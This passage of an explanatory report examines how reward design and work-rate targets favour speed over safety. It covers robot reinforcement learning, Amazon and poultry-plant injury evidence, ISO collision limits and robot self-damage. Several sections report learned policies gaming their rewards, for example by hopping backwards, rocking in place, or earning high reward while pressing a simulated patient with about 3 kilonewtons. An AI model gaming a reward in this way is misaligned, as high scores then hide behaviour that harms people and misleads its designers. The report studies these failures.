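A reward function with no speed term can still strongly favor speed, because the discount factor γ gives a reward less weight with each step of delay. When Yuan and colleagues removed their speed term, the discount factor was the only remaining incentive to hurry, and training became unstable.

If a robot earns 1 point for finishing after k steps, and reward is discounted by a factor γ per step, the point is worth γᵏ at the start. *What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success* (2026) uses this quantity with γ = 0.99 to score each moment of a successful attempt. *Offline Policy Evaluation for Manipulation Policies via Discounted Liveness Formulation* (2026) runs a similar calculation backwards to recover the number of remaining steps from the value, so a discounted success reward also measures time to completion.

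With γ = 0.99 and 50 steps a second, the weight of a reward changes like this:

- After 69 steps, or about 1.4 seconds, it has halved.
- After 10 seconds it is 0.7 per cent.
- After a minute, or 3,000 steps, it is 0.99³⁰⁰⁰, which is about 0.00000000000008.

Damage a minute later effectively does not count, because its penalty would have to be about 12 trillion points to outweigh a single point now.

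The discount also exaggerates the value of small savings in time. In the packing example, the careful method took 40 seconds and the hasty one 36. The 4-second difference is 200 steps, so at the start of the episode a carton packed by the hasty method is worth 7.5 times as much as one packed by the careful method. If a failed carton gets no reward, training would favour the hasty method even if it failed six times out of seven.

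Designers can avoid such extremes by setting γ to 0.999, so that the weight halves in about 14 seconds and falls to 5 per cent after a minute. Making fewer decisions has a similar effect, because the discount applies per decision, not per second. Yuan and colleagues' speed policy chooses a speed only about five times a second, so 0.99 per decision would also give a half-life of about 14 seconds. *What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success* uses 0.99, which fits better there because its tasks mostly take under 150 steps. Amin and colleagues use no discount, and their time pressure comes from the penalty per step.

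But removing the discount only gives full weight to rewards at the end of the episode, and gears wear too slowly for the damage to show up by then. Penalties on torque and acceleration partly address this by immediately lowering the reward for behavior that causes wear later, provided the designers know the cause in advance.

### Designing by trial and error

Designers mostly find the terms and weights by trial and error. They write a reward, train a policy, watch what it does and change the reward. Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 practitioners for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), and 92 per cent said they had designed their latest reward this way.

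Booth and colleagues then watched 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning, most of them graduate students, design a reward for a toy problem. A program moves around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It should spend as many of its 200 steps as possible not hungry, but it can eat only when it isn't thirsty. The participants chose only four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Even so, 53 per cent submitted rewards that failed to encode the task.

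The main cause was that people judged single steps instead of totals. Eighty-three per cent of participants ranked the four states by how good each one seemed, and only 30 per cent mentioned that rewards add up over time. One participant chose −1 for hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for only hungry, −0.35 for only thirsty, and 1 for neither. The last state rightly gets the highest number, but the best policy under this reward is to stay at the water and keep drinking, which earns 0.3 at every step while the program stays hungry.

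Participants also fitted their rewards to one learning algorithm. Booth and colleagues retested the rewards of 22 participants with three standard algorithms. For 15 of them, a reward they had tried and rejected did much better than their final choice with at least one algorithm. In a separate experiment, one reward produced a total score of roughly 87,000 to 102,000 with a discount factor of 0.8, but only 5,000 to 20,000 with 0.99. A weight that produces careful behaviour in one training setup may therefore not do so in another.

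The grid was very simple, and a robot designer has more than the hour the participants had. But robot rewards also have many more numbers to get wrong.

### Rewards written by language models

Since around 2023, researchers have used language models for much of this trial and error. In Eureka, the best-known method, a language model reads a description of the task and the simulator's source code, then writes several reward functions as short programs. The software trains a policy with each one and keeps the reward whose policy scores best on the task. The model then gets a record of how each term changed during training and writes new reward functions.

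*Debate2Create* (2026) has language models design the robot's body as well as its reward. One model proposes changes to the body, and another criticises them and writes the reward. Four more comment on speed, stability, energy use and novelty. This process can catch some flaws. After robots earned reward by rocking back and forth, the reward-writing model added a penalty for moving backwards. However, the comments on stability and energy only feed into the next round, and the design with the highest score wins. The score adds up the robot's distance from its starting point at every step, so it favours robots that get far away quickly.

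*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, a benchmark published in October 2026 by researchers at Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh, is the broadest test of such methods. It represents 14 published methods in a common format and compares six of them on 21 simulated tasks from four suites. Most searches ran for five rounds of eight rewards and so trained 40 policies each. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 wrote all the rewards.

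A method called REvolve did best overall, and the other five were hard to tell apart. The researchers also tested 30 individual design choices, such as giving the model a longer history of earlier attempts, and only four clearly helped. They combined a few simple choices into two new methods, which ranked first and second. Extra rounds brought less and less improvement, probably because the model mostly adjusted the weights of existing terms and seldom changed the reward's structure. This matters for side effects because adjusting weights cannot add a missing term.

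To check whether high scores meant good behaviour, two of the researchers rated 257 video clips without knowing which method had produced them. They judged how fully the robot completed the task and, for most clips, how natural the behaviour looked. The table compares their completion ratings with the benchmark scores, both on a scale from 0 to 1. A correlation of 1 would mean that the clips ranked in the same order on both.

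| Suite | Tasks | Mean score | Mean human rating | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World | An arm moves objects, doors and drawers | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| MuJoCo | Simple bodies run, swim, balance and reach | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Assistax | An arm helps a patient, for example with feeding | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| HumanoidBench | A humanoid walks and crawls | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.26 |

The weak agreement in the last two suites has opposite causes. In Assistax, the raters' judgments were more favourable than the scores because a video doesn't show whether the tool is touching the patient, or how hard. In HumanoidBench, the scores were more favourable. Nine of the 67 walking and crawling clips earned more than 75 per cent of the available reward, but the raters found all nine unnatural. The researchers also wrote two simple programs by hand that earned about as much by hopping backwards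 or rocking in place.

There were only two raters, and they were not impartial because they had worked on the study. They agreed well on completion, with a correlation of 0.83, but less well on naturalness, at 0.54. The Assistax correlation is also very uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval from 0 to 0.76. The hopping and rocking programs are stronger evidence because they show, independently of the ratings, that the reward can be high without normal walking or crawling.

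The worst case came from an Assistax task in which a robot arm scratches a patient's itch. One policy earned at least 75 per cent of the reward that comes with the task, yet at one point it pressed on the simulated patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, about the weight of 300 kilograms. The researchers say that would be enough to cause severe pain. The policy scored poorly on a separate Assistax reward meant to reflect the patient's preferences.

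The task's standard reward already contained contact-force terms, so the problem must lie in their form, their weight, or how they add up. An episode has 1,000 steps, and the penalty for a brief moment of extreme force can be small compared with the total reward the robot collects during the rest.

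## Did faster work injure people, and why did the metrics miss it?

Employers who time work closely also keep injury records, so they could check whether speed hurts people. Some of the most detailed recent evidence comes from Amazon's warehouses and American meat plants. Most of it is correlational, and Amazon disputes part of it. On balance, it suggests that people who repeat a movement more often per minute have a higher risk of musculoskeletal disorders (damage to muscles, tendons, nerves or joints that often builds up over time). The speed of the whole operation, which managers and regulators tend to look at, predicts that risk much less well.

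### Why Amazon's injuries fell in 2020

In spring 2020, injury rates at Amazon's warehouses fell 40 per cent below their 2019 level. Because of the pandemic, the company had stopped monitoring how fast people worked, paused automatic discipline for slowness and allowed unlimited unpaid time off. It set up a team called Project Soteria to find out why injuries had fallen. The team's work became widely known through *The “Injury-Productivity Trade-off”* (2024), a report by the Democratic staff of the US Senate's health and labor committee (HELP), who investigated for 18 months. They saw only some of Amazon's documents because the company withheld many that they requested.

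The Soteria team analysed records of about 423,000 workers over 28 weeks and tested 42 variables that might explain the fall. The variables most strongly linked to injury included the number of orders at a site, the number of items a worker handled per hour, and the total weight the worker lifted. At some sites, a worker's risk of injury doubled after a first write-up for slowness, which the team attributed to stress and fear of dismissal. Each extra 15 hours of time off was associated with a 15 per cent lower likelihood of a reported injury.

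These figures don't prove cause and effect, because Amazon changed several policies within a few weeks, during a pandemic that disrupted much else. The time-off result also covers only reported injuries, and a worker who can take a day off may rest a sore shoulder without reporting it. Still, the findings fit the multitask model, with write-ups acting as a stronger incentive for speed. Workers told the committee's staff that they couldn't lift boxes the way the company's safety videos taught and still reach their rate.

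The team asked to keep the pause on discipline while it studied the question further, and to test more generous time off. Amazon's leaders refused and asked for ways to reduce injuries that wouldn't lower productivity. The team then looked instead for the highest work rate that would keep the likelihood of injury below a threshold. This threshold is a constraint in the same sense as one placed on a robot. In its main calculation, the team set it at the level of injuries Amazon already had.

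The team calculated that pickers, who take items from shelves to fill orders, could handle 341 items an hour, up from 282 at the time, without more injuries. This would hold only if Amazon made seven other changes, including full staffing and more than seven times as much unpaid time off. The list also included far more write-ups, although the team's own findings linked write-ups to injuries. This contradiction suggests that the team extrapolated from correlations that might not hold under the new conditions. The committee's staff found no evidence that Amazon adopted the plan.

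### A limit of 1,940 picks

Around 2021 Amazon's ergonomists, who study how work affects the body, approached the question differently in Project Elderwand. They estimated how much repeated picking compresses the lower back, and from this they set an upper limit of 1,940 picks in a ten-hour shift. Pickers in the robotic warehouses averaged 2,398, and at some sites they could exceed 3,000. Two half-hour breaks leave nine working hours, so the rates from the two projects compare like this:

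| Rate | Picks per hour | Picks per shift | Seconds per pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elderwand's limit | 216 | 1,940 | 16.7 |
| Average in Elderwand's data | 266 | 2,398 | 13.5 |
| Soteria's figure for 2020 | 282 | 2,538 | 12.8 |
| Soteria's maximum | 341 | 3,069 | 10.6 |
| Target that several pickers reported | 350 | 3,150 | 10.3 |

Soteria's maximum is 58 per cent above Elderwand's limit. Soteria's rate only had to keep injuries from rising above an already high level, while Elderwand's had to keep the load on the back within a recommended range. Soteria's team also worked without Amazon's ergonomists.

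One of Elderwand's numbers looks wrong. The committee's staff report that the limit would cut the risk of musculoskeletal disorders by 19.1 per cent, but that figure probably describes the fall in picks. Going from 2,398 picks to 1,940 is a cut of 19.1 per cent, and the same figure appears elsewhere in Elderwand's document as a measure of excess exposure. Risk would fall by the same percentage only if it rose in strict proportion to picks, and Elderwand estimated that each 100 extra picks per shift raised injury risk by only 0.7 to 0.9 per cent. At that rate, 458 fewer picks would reduce the risk by 3 or 4 per cent, while cutting output per picker by about a fifth.

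The Elderwand team proposed software that would enforce the limit by withholding new tasks from a picker who was working too fast until the picker took a break. The team planned a small first trial to check for disruption to operations, with too few people to show any effect on disorders. In its public reply to the committee, Amazon says the pilot showed that the intervention was ineffective. A company witness in a legal case had said that the software could not enforce the limit. If so, the pilot did not show whether fewer picks would prevent injuries.

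### The dispute over cause

Amazon says that Soteria's analysis was flawed and that the company never used it. In 2022 Amazon had a second team of economists, engineers and scientists, called Core AI, examine Soteria's data. Core AI disputed that speed had a statistically significant causal effect on injuries. In its analysis, faster workers were safer, and those who averaged 250 items an hour had nearly half the injury rate of those who averaged 100. Core AI suggested that the slower workers had more "frailty", meaning a higher intrinsic likelihood of injury.

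Core AI could be right about this even if faster work is dangerous. Suppose a sturdy picker has a 4 per cent chance of injury in a year at 250 items an hour and a 5 per cent chance at 300. A frailer picker has an 8 per cent chance at 100 items an hour and a 10 per cent chance at 150. The sturdy picker is both faster and safer, but speeding up raises the risk for both. A manager considering a higher target needs to know how working faster changes the same person's risk. Core AI couldn't tell, because its data did not let it follow individuals over time.

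Its data also matched pace and injury on the same day, so someone who worked slowly because of an earlier injury would make slow work look dangerous. One man in Pennsylvania told the committee's staff that he used to pick 212 items an hour and could manage only 55 after injuring his shoulder. Core AI acknowledged these problems and acknowledged that it had no data on the targets people were trying to reach.

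Soteria, by contrast, may have overstated the link between pace and injuries. A member of Core AI testified that it had failed to control for other factors that could explain the link. In a busy season, for instance, a site may have both a faster pace and more inexperienced staff. The committee's staff never saw the data behind either analysis, so they couldn't settle the question.

A trial that changes people's work is better evidence than either analysis, and Soteria's team ran a small one. In spring 2021, at a warehouse in Washington state, pickers spent at least a quarter of each shift on a different job. Early results showed half as many musculoskeletal disorders. The average pick rate at first fell from 300 an hour to 260, but by the end of the trial it was higher than at the start. The trial covered one site for about three months and needs repeating, but it suggests that relief from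 repetition needn't reduce output much.

After six weeks of testimony, a Washington judge ruled in 2024 that state regulators had not shown Amazon's pace of work to be hazardous. Amazon says the decision survived an appeal, but when the Senate committee's findings came out, ABC News reported in *Senate report alleges Amazon rejected warehouse safety recommendations due to productivity concerns* that regulators were still appealing.

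Amazon also argues that if speed caused injuries, injuries would have risen as deliveries became faster. Instead, its US rate of recordable injuries (those that need more than basic first aid) fell by 28 per cent between 2019 and 2023. Amazon says deliveries got faster because it moved products closer to customers and removed steps. If that's right, the gain came from the method, as in Gilbreth's bricklaying. But then we can't infer from delivery speed how often a picker has to bend and reach, and the falling injury rate doesn't show that picking faster is safe.

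### Fast lines and fast hands

Researchers have measured this difference between the speed of an operation and the speed of one person's hands most directly in meat plants. In a chicken plant, machines on the evisceration line remove the birds' organs. The US International Trade Commission's *The Need for Speed* explains that this line is highly automated and separate from the area where people cut and debone the meat. The usual limit under the newer federal inspection system was 140 birds a minute, but from 2018 the US Department of Agriculture let more plants run at up to 175. The department then paid for a study of how the line speed affected workers.

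For the *Poultry Processing Line Speed Evaluation Study* (2025), Harris-Adamson, Harrison and colleagues surveyed 1,047 workers at eleven plants, filmed nearly half of them and put sensors on about a quarter to measure muscle activity. From this they calculated a risk score, the peak force of a worker's hand divided by the highest force that a professional guideline allows at that level of hand activity. If the guideline allows 3.9 on a ten-point scale, a worker who uses 7.8 has a score of 2. Earlier research on more than 4,000 workers found that carpal tunnel syndrome, a painful compression of a nerve in the wrist, was about twice as common at scores above 1 as among the least exposed workers. Of the poultry workers assessed, 81 per cent scored above 1.

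Line speed made no difference to the score, which averaged 1.4 at both the slowest plants and the fastest. But the score rose with what the researchers call piece rate, the number of birds or parts that one worker handles per minute. The term does not refer to pay here, and the study did not test whether paying people by the piece injures them. Across all jobs, the average score went from 1.1 in the slowest third of workers to 1.3 in the fastest. Among those who hang live birds on the line, it doubled from 0.9 to 1.8.

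Staffing largely explains this. In the slowest plants, an average of 6.1 people hung birds on a line that moved at 149 a minute, or about 24 birds per person per minute. In the fastest plants, an average of 7.8 people served a line at 182, or about 23 each. The fast plants had added enough people to keep each person's pace from rising, but not enough to make it safe. The researchers calculated that a line at 175 needs at least nine. In some other jobs, such as cutting breasts and shoulders, each person still worked faster at the fast plants than at the slower ones, despite the extra staff.

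The risk score counts how often the hand moves, so part of its link to piece rate is built in. Reported pain is a more independent check, and it didn't follow the same pattern. Workers reported moderate or severe pain in the arms or hands at similar rates, 41 per cent in the slowest third and 40 per cent in the fastest. One likely reason is that people in pain leave. Annual turnover averaged 86 per cent in 2023 at the seven plants that supplied figures, so the survey missed many of those who couldn't keep up.

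*Swine Processing Line Speed Evaluation Study* (Harris-Adamson, Harrison and colleagues, 2025) had a stronger design, because it compared the same six pig plants at the standard 1,106 hogs an hour and at a faster speed. At the faster speed, 46 per cent of workers were at high risk. The faster line raised risk at one plant, lowered it at another and made no clear difference at the other four. Each extra piece per minute raised a worker's odds of being at high risk by 7 per cent, so ten extra pieces per minute would roughly double them.

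In the pig plants, pain did increase with line speed, with the odds of moderate or severe pain 31 per cent higher for every additional 100 hogs an hour. This is weak evidence, because there were only six plants and they differ in many other ways, but it's a reason not to dismiss line speed altogether.

### Why industry and unions disagree

The National Chicken Council, which represents the industry, took the poultry result as support for faster lines. In its statement *Independent Study Finds No Correlation*, the council acknowledged that a higher piece rate was associated with more risk but said that adding enough workers offset this. The Star Tribune's *USDA says pig, poultry workers have high injury risk* reported that the council wanted plants to be allowed to run at 175 birds a minute or more. Unions had warned that faster lines would endanger workers, and they could cite the 81 per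 cent figure and the piece-rate result.

Both readings fit the data because they make different assumptions about staffing. Going from 140 birds a minute to 175 gives each person 25 per cent more to do if the crew stays the same, but a plant that hires enough people can speed up the line without making anyone work faster. The industry's reading therefore depends on plants hiring whenever they speed up. Some workers told the researchers that their line was short-staffed and that this made the job harder, so it isn't safe to assume that every plant will hire enough people.

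The California Department of Public Health's *Poultry slaughter establishment injury rates in the US* (2026) compares 135 plants, 44 of which had waivers to run faster. The plants with waivers had higher injury rates in every year from 2017 to 2023. But the waivers only began in 2018, so they can't explain the gap in 2017. 2017 isn't a clean baseline either, because regulators had already let some plants run at 175 birds a minute under earlier schemes. The comparison can't separate the effect of faster lines from other differences between plants that sought waivers and those that didn't.

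Repetitive motion accounts for about 17 per cent of all injuries to production workers at waiver plants and 8 per cent at other plants. That is a twofold difference in the kind of injury that a faster individual pace would be expected to cause. The department's summary gives the shares as 52.8 and 33.6 per cent of reported injuries, but those are shares of overexertion injuries only (104 of 197 and 76 of 226). The department also writes that more than 80 per cent of workers in the poultry study reported working in pain, but this confuses the risk score with the survey. In the survey, 380 of 840 workers (45 per cent) reported moderate or severe pain in the arms or hands.

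### How a machine sets a person's pace

A robot can make people work faster even if it never touches them. In Amazon's robotic warehouses, low wheeled robots carry tall shelving pods to a picker who stands at a station. In a conventional warehouse, the picker walks to the shelves, and the walk rests the arms, much as walking back from the car did for Taylor's pig-iron loaders. The robots remove this walk, and the pods often arrive back to back, so the next item is often already waiting.

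A comparison of 141 Amazon warehouses from 2016 to 2020 found that those with robots had 40 per cent fewer severe injuries and 77 per cent more non-severe ones, plausibly because robots take over some of the heavier and more dangerous work while the people at the stations repeat the same few movements at a higher rate. Whether the total rises depends on the mix of injuries. If a warehouse would have had 30 severe and 70 non-severe injuries without robots, it would have 18 and 124 with them, and the total would rise from 100 to 142. The total would fall only if more than about two-thirds of the original injuries were severe.

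Soteria's team later proposed slowing the robots by leaving a gap of 10 to 15 seconds before each new pod. Suppose a picker takes three items from every pod at the average rate of 266 an hour, or about 41 seconds per pod. A ten-second gap would raise that to 51 seconds and lower the rate to about 213 an hour, just under Elderwand's limit. Core AI recommended against a trial of these gaps, and Amazon did not run one.

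Amazon says it bases its expected rates on what workers at a site actually achieve. So when faster pods speed up most of the pickers, the expected rate can rise for everyone, including those who were already struggling. According to the committee's staff, the slowest 5 per cent in such jobs can be written up automatically, although in October 2020 Amazon sent these write-ups only to people working at less than half the expected rate.

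### Why the usual figures missed the harm

Amazon defends its targets by saying that the vast majority of its workers already meet them. This doesn't show that the targets are safe, because a damaged tendon may result from many thousands of movements. Taylor's evidence for the pig-iron task has the same weakness. Elderwand estimates that 100 extra picks in a shift raise the risk of injury by less than 1 per cent, which no supervisor could notice, but the extra output appears in the count the same day.

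Rest allowances could limit this damage, but Harris-Adamson and colleagues point out that employers don't typically base them on the risk of musculoskeletal disorders. The researchers recommend adding enough time to bring the risk score below 1. People who hang live birds at the fastest plants handle an average of 25.7 a minute. The researchers' limit is 20.2, so each bird would need 27 per cent more time, well above the 15 per cent allowed in the earlier packing example.

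When the harm does appear, it is often in records that nobody compares with output. Amazon's software counts picks as they happen, but an injury enters the official log only if the worker reports it and it needs more than first aid. In the poultry survey, about 70 per cent of workers remembered pain when they started the job, and nearly a quarter of those still had it. Of the workers with pain in the past year, 44 per cent had told neither a supervisor nor the plant's nurse, and several said they treated themselves with ordinary painkillers after work. Someone who quits because of pain is counted as turnover, and the line's production figures look no worse once a replacement has learned the job.

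Even among recorded injuries, falling rates can hide a rise in the milder ones. Amazon reports that between 2019 and 2023 its rate of recordable injuries fell by 28 per cent, and its rate of injuries that kept someone off work for at least a day fell by 75 per cent. If 45 of every 100 recordable injuries in 2019 were of this more serious kind, then by 2023 there would be 72 injuries for the same hours of work, 11 of them serious and 61 milder. The milder group would have grown from 55 to 61 while both published rates fell. This happens whenever serious injuries made up more than about 37 per cent of the 2019 total. It could mean that injuries became less severe, which would be progress, or that managers gave lighter duties to more injured people who would once have stayed at home.

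An average across workplaces can also hide a large increase in risk at one of them. At one of the pig plants, 27 per cent of workers moved into a higher-risk position when the line sped up, and 3 per cent moved into a lower-risk one. At another plant with a similar top speed, 9 per cent moved into a higher-risk position and 24 per cent into a lower-risk one. If the two plants were the same size, pooling them would show a net 4 or 5 per cent of workers moving to higher risk.

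## What damage does a faster robot do to people it touches and to itself?

If a robot arm makes the same movement in 20 per cent less time, it travels 25 per cent faster at every point along the path. Kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, so the arm carries 56 per cent more energy into anything it hits. The torque that starts and stops the arm grows with the inverse square of the time, so it also rises 56 per cent. The extra energy can injure a person, and the extra torque wears out the arm's gears. Neither effect lowers a reward for sealed cartons unless an injury or a breakdown stops the work within the episode.

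### How fast a robot may hit a hand

Traditional industrial robots work behind fences. In 2016, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published a technical specification, ISO/TS 15066, for robots that work beside people. One of its four modes, power and force limiting, lets the robot touch a person as long as the force and pressure stay under a limit for that part of the body. The limits are based partly on tests at the University of Mainz, where researchers pressed on 29 areas of the body in 100 healthy adults to find the load at which pain began. Pain starts at lower loads than injury, so the limits leave some margin before injury.

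In 2025 ISO revised its standard for robot installations, ISO 10218-2, and copied these limits unchanged into an annex. The revised standard uses "collaborative" only for applications, no longer for robots, since an arm that is harmless holding a sponge may be dangerous holding a knife. The British edition, BSI's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), has a clause on checking the force limits in the finished installation, and gives European countries until March 2027 to withdraw conflicting national standards.

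A force limit is hard to apply directly, because the robot has to be slow enough before it hits anyone. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, show how the specification turns force into speed:

1. Part of the robot, with mass m_R, moves at speed v towards a body part with mass m_H, which is at rest. The flesh between them acts as a spring of stiffness k.
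2. The contact slows the robot and pushes the body part along until both move at the same speed. Because momentum stays constant, that speed is v × m_R/(m_R + m_H). At this moment the flesh is most compressed and the force is at its peak.
3. By then the two masses together have lost kinetic energy of ½μv², where μ = m_R × m_H/(m_R + m_H).
4. The spring has stored that energy. A spring that pushes back with force F holds F²/(2k).

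Setting ½μv² equal to F²/(2k) gives the highest speed at which the force stays within its limit:

v = F/√(μk)

Both masses are effective masses, meaning how heavy each side feels at the point of contact. The specification calculates the robot's as half the mass of its moving parts plus the mass of whatever it carries, which is about 5.5 kilograms for an unloaded Franka Panda, a common research arm. Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi (2023), in *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066*, list the specification's values for the body. The hand and the chest both have a permitted force of 140 newtons, about the weight of 14 kilograms. The hand has a stiffness of 75 newtons per millimetre and an effective mass of 0.6 kilograms. The chest is softer, at 25 newtons per millimetre, and much heavier, at 40 kilograms.

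For the hand, μ is 5.5 × 0.6 ÷ 6.1 = 0.541 kilograms, and the speed limit is 140 ÷ √(0.541 × 75,000) = 0.70 metres per second. For the chest, μ is 5.5 × 40 ÷ 45.5 = 4.84 kilograms, and the limit is 140 ÷ √(4.84 × 25,000) = 0.40 metres per second. The chest has the lower limit despite its softer flesh because it is much heavier than the hand. The robot pushes a light hand aside before the flesh has compressed very far.

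A hand can't move aside if there is a table behind it. The body part then behaves as if it were infinitely heavy, and μ becomes the whole mass of the robot. The permitted force also depends on how long the contact lasts. For a contact shorter than half a second it is twice as high, except on the skull and face. The same arm therefore has very different speed limits, in metres per second:

| Body part | Free to move, longer contact | Free to move, brief contact | Trapped |
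|---|---|---|---|
| Hand | 0.70 | 1.39 | 0.22 |
| Chest | 0.40 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| Face | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

Zanella and colleagues criticise the specification because it lowers the permitted force for contacts that might trap someone but keeps the formula for a body part that can recoil. An arm that follows the specification could hit a trapped hand at 0.70 metres per second, which by the same model produces about 450 newtons, more than three times the limit. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) reports that the final draft of the revised standard treated any contact below a fixed speed of 0.25 metres per second as safe in a reduced-speed mode. At that speed the arm would press on a face with about 107 newtons, above the limit of 65.

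Carrying a 3-kilogram load also lowers the speed limit for contact with the chest from 0.40 to 0.33 metres per second, so a gripper that picks up more mugs at once may have to move more slowly near people. The area of contact has a larger effect. The force values assume that the robot touches at most one square centimetre of skin, and Zanella and colleagues calculate that doubling this area doubles the permitted speed. A sharp edge lowers the permitted speed because it concentrates the same force on less skin.

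Under these limits, a robot arm with no information about what it might hit has to move slowly enough to be safe for a trapped face. Zanella and colleagues find that it could move more than ten times as fast with reliable information that it could only hit a person's arm or a torso with nothing behind it. Good sensors could safely recover much of that speed. But a plant under pressure to raise throughput can also get it by assuming that nobody's hand will be against the table, and the output figures would be the same either way.

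The limits also cover only single contacts. Someone who carries a panel with a robot, or guides its arm by hand all day, takes a small load thousands of times. Zanella and colleagues point out that existing standards don't address the strain injuries this could cause. The fast pace of work in warehouses and meat plants caused the same kind of harm.

### The driverless forklift

The speed formula assumes that nothing keeps pushing after the impact, but a machine with a motor or a heavy raised load can crush a trapped person no matter how slowly it moves.

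In December 2015 a driverless forklift killed a 45-year-old dock coordinator at a water-bottling plant in Washington State. *Warehouse Worker Crushed by Forks of Laser Guided Vehicle* (Washington State FACE Program, 2018) describes the case, based on preliminary data. The warehouse's forklifts carried pallets of bottles and had sensors to detect people and objects in their path. When a sensor detected something, the forklift stopped and sounded an alarm until a worker removed the obstacle, then started moving again by itself.

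Long strips of plastic wrap often tore off the pallets, stuck to the forks and set off the alarm. According to the manufacturer's manual, workers were supposed to press the emergency stop before removing anything, which would keep the vehicle still until someone reset it by hand. The investigators believe the coordinator reached for a strip of plastic under the raised forks without pressing the stop. He was probably bending or kneeling where the sensors couldn't detect him. Once the plastic was gone, the vehicle resumed its task, and the forks came down and crushed him against the wheel cover.

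The narrative doesn't mention any target for the coordinator's pace, so it isn't evidence that he was hurrying. But the design made it faster to skip the stop than to follow the manual, which required workers to stop the vehicle, clear the plastic and reset the vehicle. Harmless plastic set off alarms often, so workers had to choose the slower way many times, and skipping the stop even once could be fatal.

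The investigators recommended training, refresher courses and spot checks, which still depend on a worker taking the extra step every time. Requiring someone to reset the vehicle before it could restart would add a little time to each alarm but remove that dependence. The 2025 standard for robot installations has separate clauses on restart interlocks and on unexpected restarts.

Nobody knows how common such accidents are. Schoonover, Rappin and colleagues explain in *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations to Improve the Safety of New Types* that American injury records have no standard code for robots and seldom describe how a robot injured someone. Investigators in Washington State search the state's injury data for keywords to find cases.

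### When the task is to push a person

Some robots have to use force on people to do their job. Medics roll an injured person over to check for wounds on the other side, and they must keep the spine straight because twisting a damaged spine can cause paralysis. *Safe Physical Human-Robot Rolling Technique on Realistic Human Models using Reinforcement Learning* (Williams, Peiros and colleagues, 2026) trains a policy to do this in simulation. The policy chooses two places to push on the body and adjusts the force at each step.

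The reward gives 200 points for a successful roll and penalises bending the spine, rolling too fast, lifting the body off the ground, letting the shoulders turn ahead of the hips, and using force. Williams and colleagues tested the policy 100 times on each of five simulated bodies it had not been trained on. It completed 85.3 per cent of the rolls and met the safety limits in 70.2 per cent, so roughly one completed roll in six was unsafe.

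They then removed terms from the reward one at a time and retrained the policy each time. Without the force penalty, the policy earned a higher raw reward and used far more force to get it. Part of that rise in reward would have occurred even if the robot had behaved exactly as before, because one fewer penalty was being subtracted. The increase in force matters more, because it shows that pushing harder helped the policy earn the other rewards and that only the penalty had kept the force down.

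Williams and colleagues give figures for a similar run, though not for that one. When they removed the penalty for letting the body swivel on the ground, the average reward rose from 264.8 to 276.3, but successful rolls fell from 70.2 to 65.0 per cent and the force rose from 227 to 247 newtons. A designer who compared only the rewards would have picked the worse policy.

Williams and colleagues also tested a method without learning, which pushed with a constant strong force at the places clinicians recommend. It rolled the body over in 79.7 per cent of attempts, nearly as often as the trained policy, so the two methods look almost equally good by completion rate alone. But none of the constant-force rolls was safe. The body turned at 7 radians per second, more than one full turn per second, compared with 0.9 under the trained policy. The spine twisted by as much as 27 degrees, against a limit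 of 10.

All of this happened in simulation, and Williams and colleagues say that tests on people would first need formal safety guarantees. Their penalties show only that a designer can discourage harms that the designer thought to include and the simulator measures. The scratching policy that pressed with 3 kilonewtons did so even though its reward also included force terms.

### Gears that broke at football

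Robots also damage themselves when they move fast, and designers tend to notice this sooner because they have to pay for the repairs. Haarnoja, Moran and colleagues give an early example in *Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023). They trained a humanoid robot 51 centimetres tall to play one-against-one football in simulation, then transferred the learned skills to real robots without further training.

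During fast gaits and hard kicks, the shock of the feet striking the ground or the ball broke the gears in the robots' knees. Haarnoja and colleagues penalised peaks in knee torque above 5 newton-metres, and the penalty grew with the size and duration of each peak. After that, the knee gears rarely broke.

The simulated motors could produce at most 4.1 newton-metres, which is below the threshold, so the penalty applied to loads that the ground forced on the joint. Many walking rewards penalize only the motor's own effort, and such a penalty would have missed much of the load that was breaking these gears.

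Training also taught the robot to lean forward as it walked, which made it faster. This worked well in simulation, but the real robot often lost its balance and fell on its face. Haarnoja and colleagues added a reward term for staying within 11.5 degrees of upright. With both terms, the robot still walked at 0.57 metres per second, nearly three times as fast as the walking program that came with it. They don't report how fast it would have been without the two terms.

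Haarnoja and colleagues could add these terms only because they had watched robots break and fall. The hip joints still worked loose and the position sensors still drifted, so the robots played noticeably worse after a short time and needed regular maintenance. They changed the hardware to spread the load on the hips more evenly.

### Falling on the cheap parts

A single fall can destroy expensive parts of a larger humanoid. Researchers have therefore trained policies solely to limit damage from falls, at first mostly in simulation or on small robots. In *SafeFall*, Meng, Liu and colleagues (2025) use one network to predict when a fall has become unavoidable, then hand control to a policy trained to limit the damage. They tested it on the Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints.

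The reward penalizes the contact force on each part of the robot, multiplied by a weight that reflects how much the part costs to replace and how essential it is to the robot. The head and hands have a weight of 1,000, the shins and shoulders 1, and the torso, thighs and elbows 0.5, so one newton on the head is penalized as much as 2,000 newtons on the torso. Other terms penalize loads on the joints, including torque above each motor's rating.

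In simulation, the share of falls in which the head or hands hit something dropped to 0.7 per cent, from 99 per cent when the robot kept trying to walk and 56 per cent when it went limp. Peak contact force was 68 per cent lower than when the robot kept trying to walk and 59 per cent lower than when it went limp. On the real robot, Meng and colleagues measured only the impulse (force multiplied by time), which was 22 per cent lower than in a limp fall. That is close to the 18 per cent reduction in simulation, but we can infer little from it about the forces on individual parts.

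Shi, Lyu and Wang (2025), in *Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, first rewarded the robot for bracing with its arms, because people put out their hands when they fall. The robot learned to hold its arms straight against the ground, which would probably have broken the joints. The researchers replaced this reward with penalties on contact forces, joint torques and joints that slam into the end of their range. The robot then learned to bend its arms into a triangle, which spreads the impact over several joints.

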